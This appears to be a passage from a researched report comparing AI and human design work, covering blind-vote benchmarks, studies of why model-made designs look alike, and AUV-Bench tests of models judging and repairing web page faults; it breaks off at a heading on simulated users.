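An earlier test by Contra suggests why close results like the one between Fable 5.2 and the human designs are hard to interpret. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty et al., 2026), 28 professionals compared AI outputs in five fields, including landing pages and desktop apps. Each field had four models and no human entry. The judges saw every pair of outputs for each prompt, then rated each output from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked.

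The prompts followed three stages of a design job: finding a direction, developing it into a mock-up and refining the result. The team measured agreement among the judges with Kendall's W, which is 0 when their rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. For landing pages, W fell from 0.484 in the first stage to 0.293 in the mock-up stage, then rose only to 0.333 in refinement.

In the first stage, the judges largely agreed on a favourite. By the refinement stage, all four models produced acceptable pages, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4. The judges increasingly cited personal taste to explain their votes, and one judge of desktop apps described choosing what looked best "in my eyes".

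When a human design gets 54% of the votes against a model's, it may be slightly better, or the two may be equally good in styles that appeal to different people. The average vote may then not matter much to a client. A clinic that wants to look calm and one that wants to look modern could reasonably choose different designs, whatever most professionals prefer.

For advertising images, however, agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.549 as work progressed, because judges increasingly focused on things they could check, such as whether the type was readable. Only about five people judged each field, so the exact figures are uncertain.

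The winning model also changed with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons on early landing-page ideas. When the prompts introduced a design system, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 68.9%, partly because judges thought it followed the prompt and the grid more closely. Claude led again in refinement, with 60.0%. The best model for early ideas may therefore not be the best at following a company's existing rules, which is a large part of product design in established firms.

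### What the public prefers

Design Arena lets anyone vote on designs made by AI models. A visitor types a request, and four randomly chosen models answer it. The visitor then sees the designs in anonymous pairs and casts up to five votes to rank the four. The site counts every vote equally and treats a model's rating as preliminary until the model has enough comparisons, typically 200. According to The Design Tools' *DesignArena* (2026), the site had collected more than 30,000 of these contests by 21 November 2026.

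Rozier (2026), in *Web design*, lists 23 Design Arena rankings, including ones for websites, mobile apps, games, 3D work and office documents. Visitors' requests are also far more varied than 33 client briefs. Design Arena can show which model people prefer, but its method does not allow human entries, so it cannot show whether any model is as good as a designer.

Untrained voters are fairly good judges of design. In Tanner and Landay's *I Know It When I See It*, 53 novice and 52 expert designers compared websites for aesthetic appeal. The novices picked the higher-rated site 76.5% of the time, and the experts 81.2%. The size of the gap between the two sites' ratings mattered most. Public votes should therefore expose a bad model, but be less reliable for ranking the best few, where the differences are small.

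Professionals and the public may also want different things. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 overtook Claude Fable 5 in Design Arena's ranking for web pages written in HTML. Udinmwen (2026), in *China's answer to Claude's Fable 5 comes top*, attributed this to its reliable, template-like layouts. Five months later, Contra's professionals put GLM-5.3 Prime 310 points below Claude Fable 5.2, which implies they would prefer Fable's design about 86% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models were newer and the requests were different. It is plausible, though, that professionals tire of templates sooner than people who see fewer of them.

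Contra's *Methodology* reports that graphic designers make up about 15% of its wider network and UI designers about 9%. If Contra's 68 judges had a similar mix, many of them would have been experts in how a page looks but had less experience of how people use software, which could have influenced their votes.

### What students thought of AI and human screens

Few studies have asked non-designers to compare AI-designed screens with human-designed ones. Romero, Wiese and colleagues (2026), in *Usable but Conventional*, showed ten designs to 92 students in Brazil without saying who had made them. All ten were for the same desktop system, which would help teachers plan activities for autistic pupils. Five AI tools, including Stitch and Lovable, each made one design from the same prompt. A researcher with UX experience made the other five.

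The students rated each design on eight scales, such as confusing to clear and conventional to inventive. Scores run from −3 to +3, and those between −0.8 and +0.8 count as neutral.

| Design | Made by | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F | UX Pilot, a Figma plugin | 0.720 |
| A | Human | 0.702 |
| H | Human | 0.601 |
| C | Uizard | 0.569 |
| G | Lovable | 0.353 |
| E | Human | 0.307 |
| B | Stitch | 0.302 |
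| I | Magic Patterns | 0.212 |
| D | Human | 0.121 |
| J | Human | 0.107 |

The AI designs averaged 0.43 and the human designs 0.37, a negligible difference on a scale that spans six points. The designs differed from each other by more than chance would explain, but both AI and human designs appeared near the top and bottom. Romero and colleagues concluded that neither AI nor human authorship gave a consistent advantage.

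The paper also concludes that AI tools tend to repeat conventional patterns, but the students' ratings do not show that the tools were more conventional than the researcher. On the scale from conventional to inventive, the AI designs averaged −0.4 and the human ones −0.5. The students found nearly all the screens easy to understand and few of them original, whoever had made them.

This is weak evidence about expert designers, because one researcher made all the human designs. The raters were students, nearly all in computer science, rather than the teachers the system was meant for. They saw only still pictures, so the study measured how usable the screens looked. Everyone also saw the ten designs in the same order, so tiredness may have lowered the scores of the later ones. Still, the result suggests that ordinary prompt-to-design tools could already produce screens that non-designers rated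 about as highly as those of one trained person.

### How quickly models are improving at design

When Design Arena's founders launched the site in 2025, they complained that models could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still generate UIs with white text on a white background" (Y Combinator, *Design Arena*). About a year later, professionals showed almost no preference between the best public model's designs and a human designer's.

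Newer models did not always score higher. Aigazine reported scores from one of Design Arena's rankings soon after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. GPT-5.1 led with 1374, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1317, Claude Opus 4 with 1315 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1313. Anthropic released those three Claude models over about seven months, and the newest scored no higher than the oldest. At those scores, voters would have preferred GPT-5.1 to any of the three only about 58% of the time.

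Some later improvements were much larger. In the Frontier Design Benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 1415 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1663, so professionals should prefer the newer model's design about 81% of the time. This gain took Kimi from well below the human designs to within 76 points of them, though part of it may come from the "Pro" version using more computing power.

Researchers can't yet calculate how fast models are catching up with people, because that would take repeated tests against the same human designs. The old Design Arena scores can't be used for this because they come from a different scale with no human on it. But Claude Fable 5.2 is only 26 points behind the human reference, so another public model will probably pass the human reference within a few months. It is much harder to estimate how long it would take a model to pass the best designers, because nobody has scored them on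 this scale.

The general pace of AI progress gives some guidance. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

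METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a program or an expert can check. The trend is therefore a better guide to when a model could build the clinic's whole app without help than to when it could design a good one. Longer horizons should still help with design, because a model that can work for longer can try more versions and fix more mistakes.

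### Physical products

There appears to be no published test in which industrial designers vote blind between AI and human designs for a physical product. Existing benchmarks mostly treat such products as engineering problems. *BikeBench* (Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether generative models can design bicycles that meet several objectives at once while obeying physical laws, human guidelines and hard constraints. Such a test can show that a model's bicycle is sound, but not whether a good industrial designer would have made a better one.

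*Benchma(r)king* (Bridle, 2026) describes an informal experiment in which the artist and writer James Bridle built a chair by combining AI's theoretical knowledge with their own carpentry skills. One chair by one maker can't show how AI compares with furniture designers, and a human did all the physical work.

A fair comparison between physical products would also cost far more than one between websites. Judges can open two web pages in a minute, and the page they see is the finished product. A picture of a kettle doesn't show whether the handle gets hot or how well the kettle pours, so the organisers would have to build both designs and let people use them. Until someone does this, the Frontier Design Benchmark's results should not be extended to industrial designers.

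## Why model designs look alike

A blind vote compares two designs for one brief, so it can't show whether a model would give the next client nearly the same design. Companies hire good designers partly to make their products look different from their competitors'. If twenty clinics asked the same model for a booking app, every director might be pleased, but patients might still confuse the apps.

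Rusia and colleagues measured this kind of repetition in digital products with Design Creativity Bench. The 160 briefs that they gave to fifteen models came from 80 design tasks, each in two versions that share a goal and a type of screen but have different products, brands and sample content. The briefs left style and layout open, and human designers made one screen for each. The benchmark has three measures:

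- **Originality** is how much a model's designs differ from those that other companies' models made for the same briefs. For the human designs, it is how much they differ from the models' designs.
- **Creative range** is how much a model's two designs for the same task differ from each other.
- **Appropriateness** is the share of a brief's yes-or-no requirements that a design meets.

### Scoring one pair of briefs

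One brief asks for a mortgage application screen for a brand called Hearthline. The applicant must be able to enter her details, review her eligibility and move to the next step. Suppose another version of the brief asks for an application to adopt a shelter dog. Both screens need a form with several steps, but a designer could reasonably make them look very different.

To compare the two screens, a program cuts each into segments, such as a navigation bar, a form or a side panel. Two image models turn a picture of each segment into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar numbers. Rusia and colleagues trained an extra layer on tens of thousands of edited segments so that altering a segment's text, colours or spacing would change the numbers only a little, while removing or reordering its contents would change them more.

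The program next pairs up the segments that match best, and leaves a segment unpaired if it resembles nothing on the other page. Large segments count for more than small ones, and segments that users must scroll to see count for less. The formulas are:

structural similarity = sum of (smaller weight × similarity) over all pairs / total weight of the heavier page

*S* = 0.9 × structural similarity + 0.1 × colour similarity

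The distinctiveness of the two designs is 1 − *S*.

Suppose the mortgage page and the adoption page each have a progress bar with a weight of 0.1 and a form with a weight of 0.6. The remaining weight of 0.3 belongs to an eligibility panel on the mortgage page and a photo of a dog on the adoption page, which are not paired and so add nothing to the similarity. If the progress bars have a similarity of 0.9 and the forms 0.5, the structural similarity is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.39. With a colour similarity of 0.7, *S* is 0.42 and the distinctiveness is 0.58, which is about the average creative range of the fifteen models.

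The scores agree fairly well with human judgement. In one check, three reviewers compared two pairs of designs in each of 100 cases and chose the pair whose designs were more alike. They reached a clear result in 80 cases, and the score matched it in 82.5% of those. The reviewers agreed with each other 85% of the time. In a second check, reviewers labelled 100 other pairs as either distinct designs or a rehash. For a randomly picked pair of each kind, the score would rank the distinct pair as more distinct 85% of the time.

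### What the models scored

The table gives the results for seven of the fifteen models, the average of all fifteen, and the human designs.

| Designs by | Originality | Creative range | Requirements met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 | 99.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.643 | 0.603 | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.637 | 0.628 | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.579 | 0.634 | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.558 | 0.589 | 98.5% |
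| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.574 | 99.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.547 | 0.615 | 96.8% |
| Average of 15 models | 0.592 | 0.581 | 97.2% |
| Humans | 0.764 | 0.902 | 98.0% |

GPT-6 Astra was the most original model and had the narrowest creative range. It seems to use its own style for almost everything. A company that chose it would get a design unlike those from other models, but quite similar to the ones GPT-6 Astra makes for other companies.

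A model's screens for two unrelated tasks were, on average, more alike than two human designs with the same goal. Distinctiveness averaged 0.811 for the model's screens and 0.902 for the human designs.

Newer versions of two model families scored higher on originality but not on creative range. Originality rose from 0.587 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.642 for GPT-6.1 Sol, while creative range fell from 0.505 to 0.487. Grok 4.7 also scored higher than Grok 4.6 on originality and slightly lower on range.

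### Whether humans are really that much more varied

The originality scores show that the models' designs resemble each other more than they resemble human work. But the human score doesn't measure how much human designers differ from each other. If every designer had drawn the same screen, and no model had drawn anything like it, the human designs would still have scored very well. To find out whether humans are more varied, Rusia and colleagues would need several human designs for each brief.

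The comparison of creative range is also uneven. Several people made the human designs, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much each designer repeats themselves. When two people design the two screens for a task, their different habits add to the score, whereas a single model always produces both of its designs. A fairer test would have one designer answer both briefs.

The designers also adapted work from public galleries such as Behance and Kombai's own, while the models had no such references. A designer who starts from a different reference each time will produce varied screens even if she has few ideas of her own. The human score of 0.902 means *S* averaged 0.098, so structural similarity averaged at most about 0.11. The two human screens for a task therefore had almost no structure in common, which suggests they often came from different references.

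Every model ran with its provider's default sampling settings, and no prompt asked for an unusual design. The scores therefore describe what people get when they don't ask for originality. Rusia and colleagues work at Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design and could benefit from evidence that general-purpose models are repetitive.

A screen can also score high on originality because it is wrong. When the team tested more models, Seed 1.6 Flash scored 0.810, higher than the humans, but met only 73.7% of the requirements. The human designs are more impressive because they were unusual and still met nearly all the requirements.

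Two other studies also found that model designs look alike, though neither had a human baseline. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 design tasks to five tools, including Claude, ChatGPT and v0. The average distances between pairs of tools fell in a narrow range, from 0.119 to 0.151 for appearance, and the paper concluded from this that the tools converged in appearance and layout. A narrow range is weak evidence of convergence, since five very different tools could also be about equally far apart.

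In the other study, *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026), 73 graduate students each made a website for a different real business, mostly with Lovable. Their grading rubric rewarded designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics". Software that grouped the sites by appearance put 64 of them into six styles. The most common style, a banner above a grid of identical cards, appeared on sites for two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card app. With other settings, the software found three to twelve styles. The students had also had the same lectures and examples, and small-business websites often look alike whoever makes them.

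The students couldn't tell how typical their own sites were. On average, they rated how much they had led the work at 67 out of 100, but these ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with how unusual their sites were. Each student saw mainly her own site, so she had little to compare it with.

### The Claude aesthetic

Some people now recognise designs made with Anthropic's tools on sight. In a New Yorker article quoted in *The Claude Aesthetic*, Kyle Chayka describes the look as cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents, large serif type with italics and highlights for emphasis, widely spaced subheadings and bars of text like a news ticker. In May, CodePen's *chris corner check it b4 u wreck it* (2026) described a restaurant's website that was instantly recognisable as Claude Code's work. The post called such designs "undeniably much nicer" than earlier ones, but "very same-y".

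CodePen guessed that Anthropic's design instructions limit the model to a small set of options. That is plausible, because Valiukas found a list of banned fonts and gradients in Claude Design's standing instructions. Banning an overused style stops the model from using it, but the model may then use another just as often. Cream and orange may have replaced purple gradients in this way.

Some designers have changed their work to avoid the look. Simson reports in *The vibes are off* that Naz Hamid redesigned his personal site without terracotta colours and serif type so that nobody would think a model had made it. A distinctive style can therefore lose its value when a popular tool adopts it, even for a designer who used it first.

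Design Creativity Bench would barely detect this look. Colour makes up only a tenth of its similarity score, and the team trained the rest of the score to ignore many changes in styling. The two Claude models in the test scored below average on originality because their screens were structured much like other models' screens. Chayka's complaint is about colours and type, so a company that gives Claude its own palette and fonts could avoid the Claude look and still get the same arrangement of cards and panels as everyone else.

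### Where the sameness comes from

AI companies first train a model, called a base model, to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code. They then train it on examples of instructions with good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers. Researchers disagree about which of these stages causes the repetition.

One explanation for why model designs look alike is that the people who rate answers for training prefer conventional ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour answers a base model would be likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Even a reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would therefore score conventional answers higher.

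Even a mild preference could have a large effect. Suppose a base model would give clinics a card grid 60% of the time, a full-page photo 30% of the time and a timeline 10% of the time. If training in effect squared these probabilities and rescaled them to total 100%, the model would choose the card grid 78% of the time and the timeline only 2%.

The other explanation is that base models already strongly favor certain answers, and later training exposes this. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests at successive stages of training. The answers were already very similar once the models had learned to follow instructions, and preference training then made them only slightly more alike.

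Fortier and colleagues also tried to change the preferences by adding unusual metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich", to the training examples. After training, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and had not learned the sandwich metaphor. It learned the metaphor only when the team included the same example five to seven times.

The base models gave varied metaphors when asked only to complete a sentence. But when "Sure! Happy to help." came before the sentence, one of them compared time to a river in 87% of its completions. This suggests that playing a helpful assistant narrows a model's choices. Learning to predict text doesn't have to cause repetition, since a perfect predictor would produce each kind of website as often as people do.

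Both explanations may be partly right. Fortier and colleagues mostly studied metaphors, and their controlled training used one small model, so their results are only indirect evidence about screen design. If the results apply to design, a lab could not fix the problem just by collecting better votes from designers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that researchers often exaggerate how alike models' answers are by using a poor baseline. Two answers to the same request will have a lot in common even if their ideas differ. When the team compared pairs of such answers, 20% to 32% passed the similarity threshold that an earlier paper had treated as a sign of repetition. The earlier paper's pairs still passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Models also compare time to a river, but people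 have done so since antiquity, and nobody can say whether models do it too often without human answers to the same request.

Another, simpler cause is that people leave most of the design unspecified. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* that a model has to turn a vague request into specific colours, layouts and content. In one of their examples, models gave a Japanese website a sparse layout and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to be dense. A user who didn't know this might have accepted the explanation.

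### What prompts, sampling and references can change

Asking for originality helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on fifteen models. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied by most measures. Among answers the team could classify, the strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 34%. But the number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and more answers were impossible to classify.

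Another option is to make the model's choices more random. Raising the usual setting, called temperature, makes unlikely tokens more common throughout the code, which can spoil the layout along with the style. Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, confined the randomness to a step before the coding starts. Their system at Google Labs has a model propose three themes, each with a colour, two fonts, a corner shape and a light or dark background. The model gives each theme a weight for how conventional it is, and a separate program draws one with probability

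*q* = *p*^(1/*τ*) / sum of *p*^(1/*τ*) over all three themes

where *p* is the theme's share of the total weight and *τ* is the temperature of the draw. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes the chances to about 47%, 33% and 19%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the shares, just as the imagined training did to the clinic layouts, and makes the conventional theme more dominant.

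With the method at a temperature of 2, five repeats of the same request used an average of 2.87 of the three themes, compared with one theme without it. The average similarity between screenshots fell from 0.68 to 0.54. An AI judge preferred the new designs in 38.8% of comparisons and the old ones in 35.3%. However, page structure stayed fairly similar, so users mostly got new colours and fonts on familiar layouts. The method could help a company avoid the Claude look, but it probably wouldn't much reduce the repetition that Design Creativity Bench measures.

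Google also tested the method on a live product for 54 days, together with a similar method for choosing pictures. About 38% of labelled conversations involved corrections, with or without the new methods. Thumbs-down ratings fell by 14.6%, but the uncertainty range included no change. The extra step made the product slightly slower and increased server errors from 0.76% to 0.80%. Users may not have valued the variety because each saw only their own designs.

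A different approach, *FocusGen* (2026), used AI critics with different invented life stories to guide image generation for five kinds of design task, including user interfaces. The average visual distance between the images was 58% higher than with a generic critic. That figure doesn't measure whether the designs were better.

References may help more, since a designer can use them to specify structure as well as style. Rusia and colleagues could test this by giving the models the galleries that their human designers used. If the gap between the models and the designers closed, much of the human advantage would have come from the references and the skill of choosing them. A designer could then use references to steer a model away from its usual designs, though software might also learn to choose good references.

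### How much distinctiveness is worth

The cost of looking alike depends partly on which models a company's competitors use. Rusia and colleagues estimate how different a new design will be from a typical AI design with the formula

expected distinctiveness = *p* × creative range + (1 − *p*) × originality

where *p* is the chance that both designs come from the same model. They set *p* at 0.1, based on usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. At that value, GPT-6 Astra ranks third of the fifteen models. If *p* were 0.5, it would rank fourteenth, because it repeats itself so much. Companies in a market where everyone uses the same design tool should therefore care more about creative range than the benchmark's overall ranking does.

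People also tend to like typical designs at first. Boussioux and colleagues cite research by Landwehr and colleagues, who found that cars with designs close to the average for their category sold better, but that people came to prefer less typical designs with repeated exposure. A founder who approves a website after one look may therefore choose the conventional version, even if an unusual one might serve the business better over several years. In 65 feedback sessions on the students' websites, business owners and customers asked for things like correct opening hours and working links, and none asked for a site that looked less like others.

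Familiar designs also have practical benefits. Sam Goree argues in *Yes, websites really are starting to look more similar* that shared code libraries probably make sites more accessible to people with visual impairments. They also help new visitors find their way around sooner. The convergence he studied began around 2007, long before language models could design a page.

Design Creativity Bench includes many tasks where these benefits matter most, such as forms, tables and settings pages. The human settings pages had a creative range of 0.89, but nobody tested whether users found them harder to use than the models' more repetitive ones. A top designer might give the clinic a distinctive welcome page but keep the kind of date picker patients expect. The familiar date picker would lower her score on the benchmark, even though patients would probably prefer it.

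## Judging designs, studying users and deciding what to build

Blind votes and similarity scores both evaluate finished screens. The clinic's designer had to study patients, decide what to build and judge her own drafts before she had a finished screen. Researchers have tested AI models on some of this earlier work, most thoroughly on judging how a web page looks.

### Judging how a page looks

*AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests twelve models on four related skills: scoring web pages for their looks, diagnosing faults, repairing them and making new pages from written requests. About 93% of the 1,395 working pages it collected are desktop layouts, so the results apply much less to phone apps.

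The team recruited 51 professional designers with at least three years' experience to produce scores that the models could be compared with. Three designers rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, such as colour, layout and how well the pictures fit the text. Seven designers gave the same extreme score every time, so the team threw out their ratings, leaving those of the other 44.

Even these 44 agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.368. It ranged from 0.328 for colour to 0.431 for layout.

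The seven strongest models ranked the pages somewhat as the designers did. Their scores had correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 with the designers' averages, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. That sounds mediocre, but one designer might not do much better. If a single rating has reliability *r*, its expected correlation with the average of three other ratings is

*r* / √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/3)

With *r* at about 0.37, as Deng and colleagues found, this gives 0.49. The figure for a designer who rated every page would probably be higher, because some of the disagreement came from mixing strict and lenient raters. Still, the best models may be close to an individual professional at ranking whole pages by their looks. They were worse at matching the designers' scores, missing the averages by 0.81 to 1.25 points.

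### Finding a fault and naming it

A designer who only knows that one page looks better than another can't tell a colleague what to change. To test for more than that, Deng and colleagues damaged 660 of the pages in small ways. Suppose a clinic's page shows three doctors on three cards with rounded corners, and the damaged copy gives one card square corners. The model sees screenshots of both versions and has to do three things:

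- **Spot** the damaged version.
- **Name** the kind of fault, which here is visual style consistency, without naming any other kind. The other options are typography, layout, spacing and colour.
- **Locate** the fault by drawing a box around the square-cornered card. The area shared by the box and the card must be at least half of the area they cover together.

A model that drew its box around all three cards would fail, because the faulty card fills only about a third of the box. If a page has several faults, the model must name every kind of fault present and locate each fault, with no false alarms. The exact chain success rate is the share of pages on which a model gets all of this right.

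The table shows the seven strongest models. Its last column measures how closely correct diagnosis and successful repair are connected, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect connection).

| Model | Correlation with designers | Spotted the damaged page | Exact chain | Repaired the page | Link between diagnosis and repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 91.1% | 24.7% | 75.6% | 0.32 |
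| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 | 87.6% | 19.4% | 65.5% | 0.38 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.57 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.54 | 79.5% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 0.30 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 0.50 | 79.6% | 4.1% | 45.0% | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.54 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 70.0% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.57 | 60.8% | 0.9% | 34.2% | 0.07 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always spotted the damaged page but completed the whole chain only about a quarter of the time. Locating the faults was especially hard. On a measure that penalizes both missed faults and false alarms, Claude Opus 5 scored 36.7 out of 100 and Grok 4.6 scored 6.5. None of the other five models (InternVL3.5-8B, LLaVA-OneVision2-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B, MiniCPM-V-4.6 and AesExpert-7B) completed the chain on even 1% of pages.

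These results are already somewhat out of date. The team didn't test Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, or any Gemini, Claude Fable or OpenAI GPT-6 model (such as GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra). Several of these models did well in Contra Labs' blind votes, and the best of them can probably beat 24.7%.

The 24.7% score is also hard to judge because the main results include no score for human designers on the same task. Nearly half of the pages had more than one fault, and most of the faults were mild. A designer in a hurry might also miss one slightly enlarged heading on a long page. The models could write at most 2,000 tokens per answer, which may have left some of them little room to reason.

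The faults were all visual, and 59% concerned typography. A model could find every one and still approve the "Cancel" button that caused the clinic's patients to lose their appointments.

Small faults also barely affected the overall scores that models gave. Deng and colleagues had Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max score both the original and the damaged pages. The overall score stayed exactly the same for 83.5% of pages with Qwen3.7 Plus and 86.4% with Qwen3.8 Max. If a lab used scores like these in training, it would hardly reward a model for getting the details right, and Joel Lewenstein said that Anthropic's designers are still ahead on the details.

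### Fixing a fault without diagnosing it

For the repair task, each model received the damaged page's code, a screenshot and its own earlier diagnosis, then edited the code. A repair counted only if it fixed every fault, kept the content and left the rest of the page unchanged. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 75.6% of pages, three times as often as it had completed the diagnosis.

Part of this gap comes from the strict rules about drawing boxes. When Deng and colleagues compared diagnosis with repair page by page, they therefore dropped the location requirement. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the model spotted the damaged page and named exactly the right kinds of fault. The link in the table's last column is

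*φ* = (*b* − *dr*) / √(*d*(1 − *d*)*r*(1 − *r*))

where *d* is the share of pages that the model diagnosed correctly, *r* is the share that it repaired, and *b* is the share on which it did both.

Suppose a model diagnoses 40 of 100 pages correctly and repairs 60. If the two were unrelated, it would do both on about 24 pages. If it does both on 32, *φ* is 0.33, close to Claude Opus 5's score. The model then repairs 32 of the 40 pages it diagnosed correctly (80%) and 28 of the 60 it got wrong (47%). It is clearly more likely to repair a page it has diagnosed correctly, but it also repairs many that it has misdiagnosed.

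It can do so because many faults are visible in the code. If two cards have a corner radius of 12 pixels and the next has 0, a model can make them match without seeing the page. When the team removed the screenshots, Kimi K3's repair rate fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%, and Qwen3.7 Plus's barely changed. But Qwen3.8 Max's fell from 54.7% to 25.3%, so models differ in how much they rely on seeing the page.

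Including Kimi K3's diagnosis raised the repair rate by 17.2 percentage points when the diagnosis was correct, but lowered the rate by 17.5 points when it was wrong. A wrong diagnosis can therefore be worse than none, and design tools that use a second model to criticise the first one's work carry the same risk.

The pages that models made from scratch received middling marks, with the seven strongest models averaging between 2.78 and 3.18 out of 5. GPT-5.4 scored the pages, and the team converted its scores to match the designers' scale. Kimi K3 won 79.5% of its comparisons with other models but averaged only 3.18, so a model can usually beat its rivals without making very good pages. Seven models also tried the task with Claude Code, which let them revise their work repeatedly, and their scores stayed close to 3.

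The conversion may have hidden some real differences. If GPT-5.4 agrees with designers only about as well as the tested models do, a conversion based on that agreement will pull the scores of good and bad pages towards the average. The models' score of about 3 would also be easier to interpret if new pages by human designers were scored in the same way.

### Checking whether people can use it

Usability specialists have two main ways to find problems like the clinic's misleading button. In user testing, they watch people try to complete tasks. In heuristic evaluation, experts check the interface against general principles, such as preventing errors and giving users control. Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich introduced heuristic evaluation, and Nielsen's list of ten principles is still the standard. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) explains that expert reviews are quicker and cheaper than user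 tests but less consistent, because experts notice different problems and disagree about which are serious.

An AI model can do such a review in minutes, but it needs to see the interface in use. *Towards LLM-Based Usability Analysis for Recommender User Interfaces* (2025) gave a model screenshots of interfaces that recommend things to users, so the model missed anything that appeared only after a click or when the mouse passed over an element. It also applied some criteria inconsistently, such as how much detail counts as an explanation. The paper concluded that models could reduce experts' work but not replace their reviews, and that researchers still had to compare models' reviews with experts' systematically.

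Video is one way to avoid the screenshot problem. The system in *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model a screen recording, a description of the app and the user's task, and has it check each of Nielsen's ten principles separately. For the principle of user control, for example, it checks whether people can easily undo or leave an action. Checking the principles separately produces duplicates. The clinic's "Cancel" button could appear in the report as an unclear label, a failure to prevent errors and an action that patients can't undo, though the designer would fix all three by changing one screen.

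In *UXBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore working web interfaces from ten product families and then report on them. The team gave each report to the same AI repair agent and measured whether the agent could use it to improve the interface. The models differed meaningfully in how useful their reports were, and different models led for different kinds of product. A company would therefore do well to test an AI reviewer on its own kind of product before relying on it.

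Vague remarks like "improve the navigation" earn less credit under this method than they would if we counted the problems in a report, because they give the repair agent little to work with. But the agent can also improve a page without help, as the models in AUV-Bench did when their diagnosis was wrong, so a fair score should subtract the improvement it makes with no report. An interface that looks better after the repair may also be no easier for patients to use, and only a test with patients could show whether it is.

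### Nielsen's plan to measure progress

These studies show what particular models could do at one time, but a company planning its staffing also needs to know how fast models are improving. In October 2025, Nielsen (2025) proposed looking for a scaling law of UX skill in *Estimating AI’s Rate of Progress with UX Design and Research Methods*. A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into a model, such as computing power, and how well it performs. Nielsen made the proposal in connection with a case study of heuristic evaluation by AI. A single case can show that AI finds some real problems, but it can't show how quickly AI is improving.

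His plan is to build a clickable prototype and keep it off the public internet so that companies can't train models on it. At least ten experts would review the prototype, because any one expert would miss problems that others find. At least twenty users would then try it, to show which of the problems the experts reported are real. Researchers would have the best AI models review the same prototype every year for at least three years.

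Nielsen wants a model's score to depend on how many problems it finds, whether they are real, whether it ranks their severity correctly, whether its advice is practical and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose user tests reveal 30 problems. An expert lists 20 problems, 12 of them real, and a model lists 80, 20 of them real. The model has found two thirds of the real problems and the expert 40%, but a designer using the model's list would have to work through 60 false alarms, compared with eight on the expert's.

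The plan has some weaknesses. One prototype might suit AI unusually well or badly, and Nielsen recommends using several if a lab can afford it. A lab that started in October 2025 would have only two yearly results by now, though models have improved a great deal. Testing each major model when it comes out would give many more results. Keeping the prototype secret is also difficult, because researchers have to send it to the companies whose models they test, unless they can run the models themselves.

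While waiting for someone to do the research, Nielsen guessed how fast AI would improve at each kind of work:

| Work | Nielsen's forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Interviewing users and analysing surveys or feedback | Fast |
| Running usability tests and seeing where users get stuck | Fast to medium |
| Turning known problems into design solutions | Medium |
| Heuristic evaluation and judging severity | Medium to slow |
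| Simulating what users do in detail | Slow |
| Simulating general human reactions, such as which design looks better | Fast |

He reasoned that interviews and surveys consist mostly of language, which models handle well. In a usability test, AI only has to understand what it sees because users reveal the problems, whereas in a heuristic evaluation it has to predict those problems from general principles.

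Deng and colleagues' results fit this reasoning fairly well, since the models they tested were much better at scoring a page overall than at finding its exact faults. But Nielsen forecast rates of improvement, which a single test can't confirm.

### Interviews and simulated users

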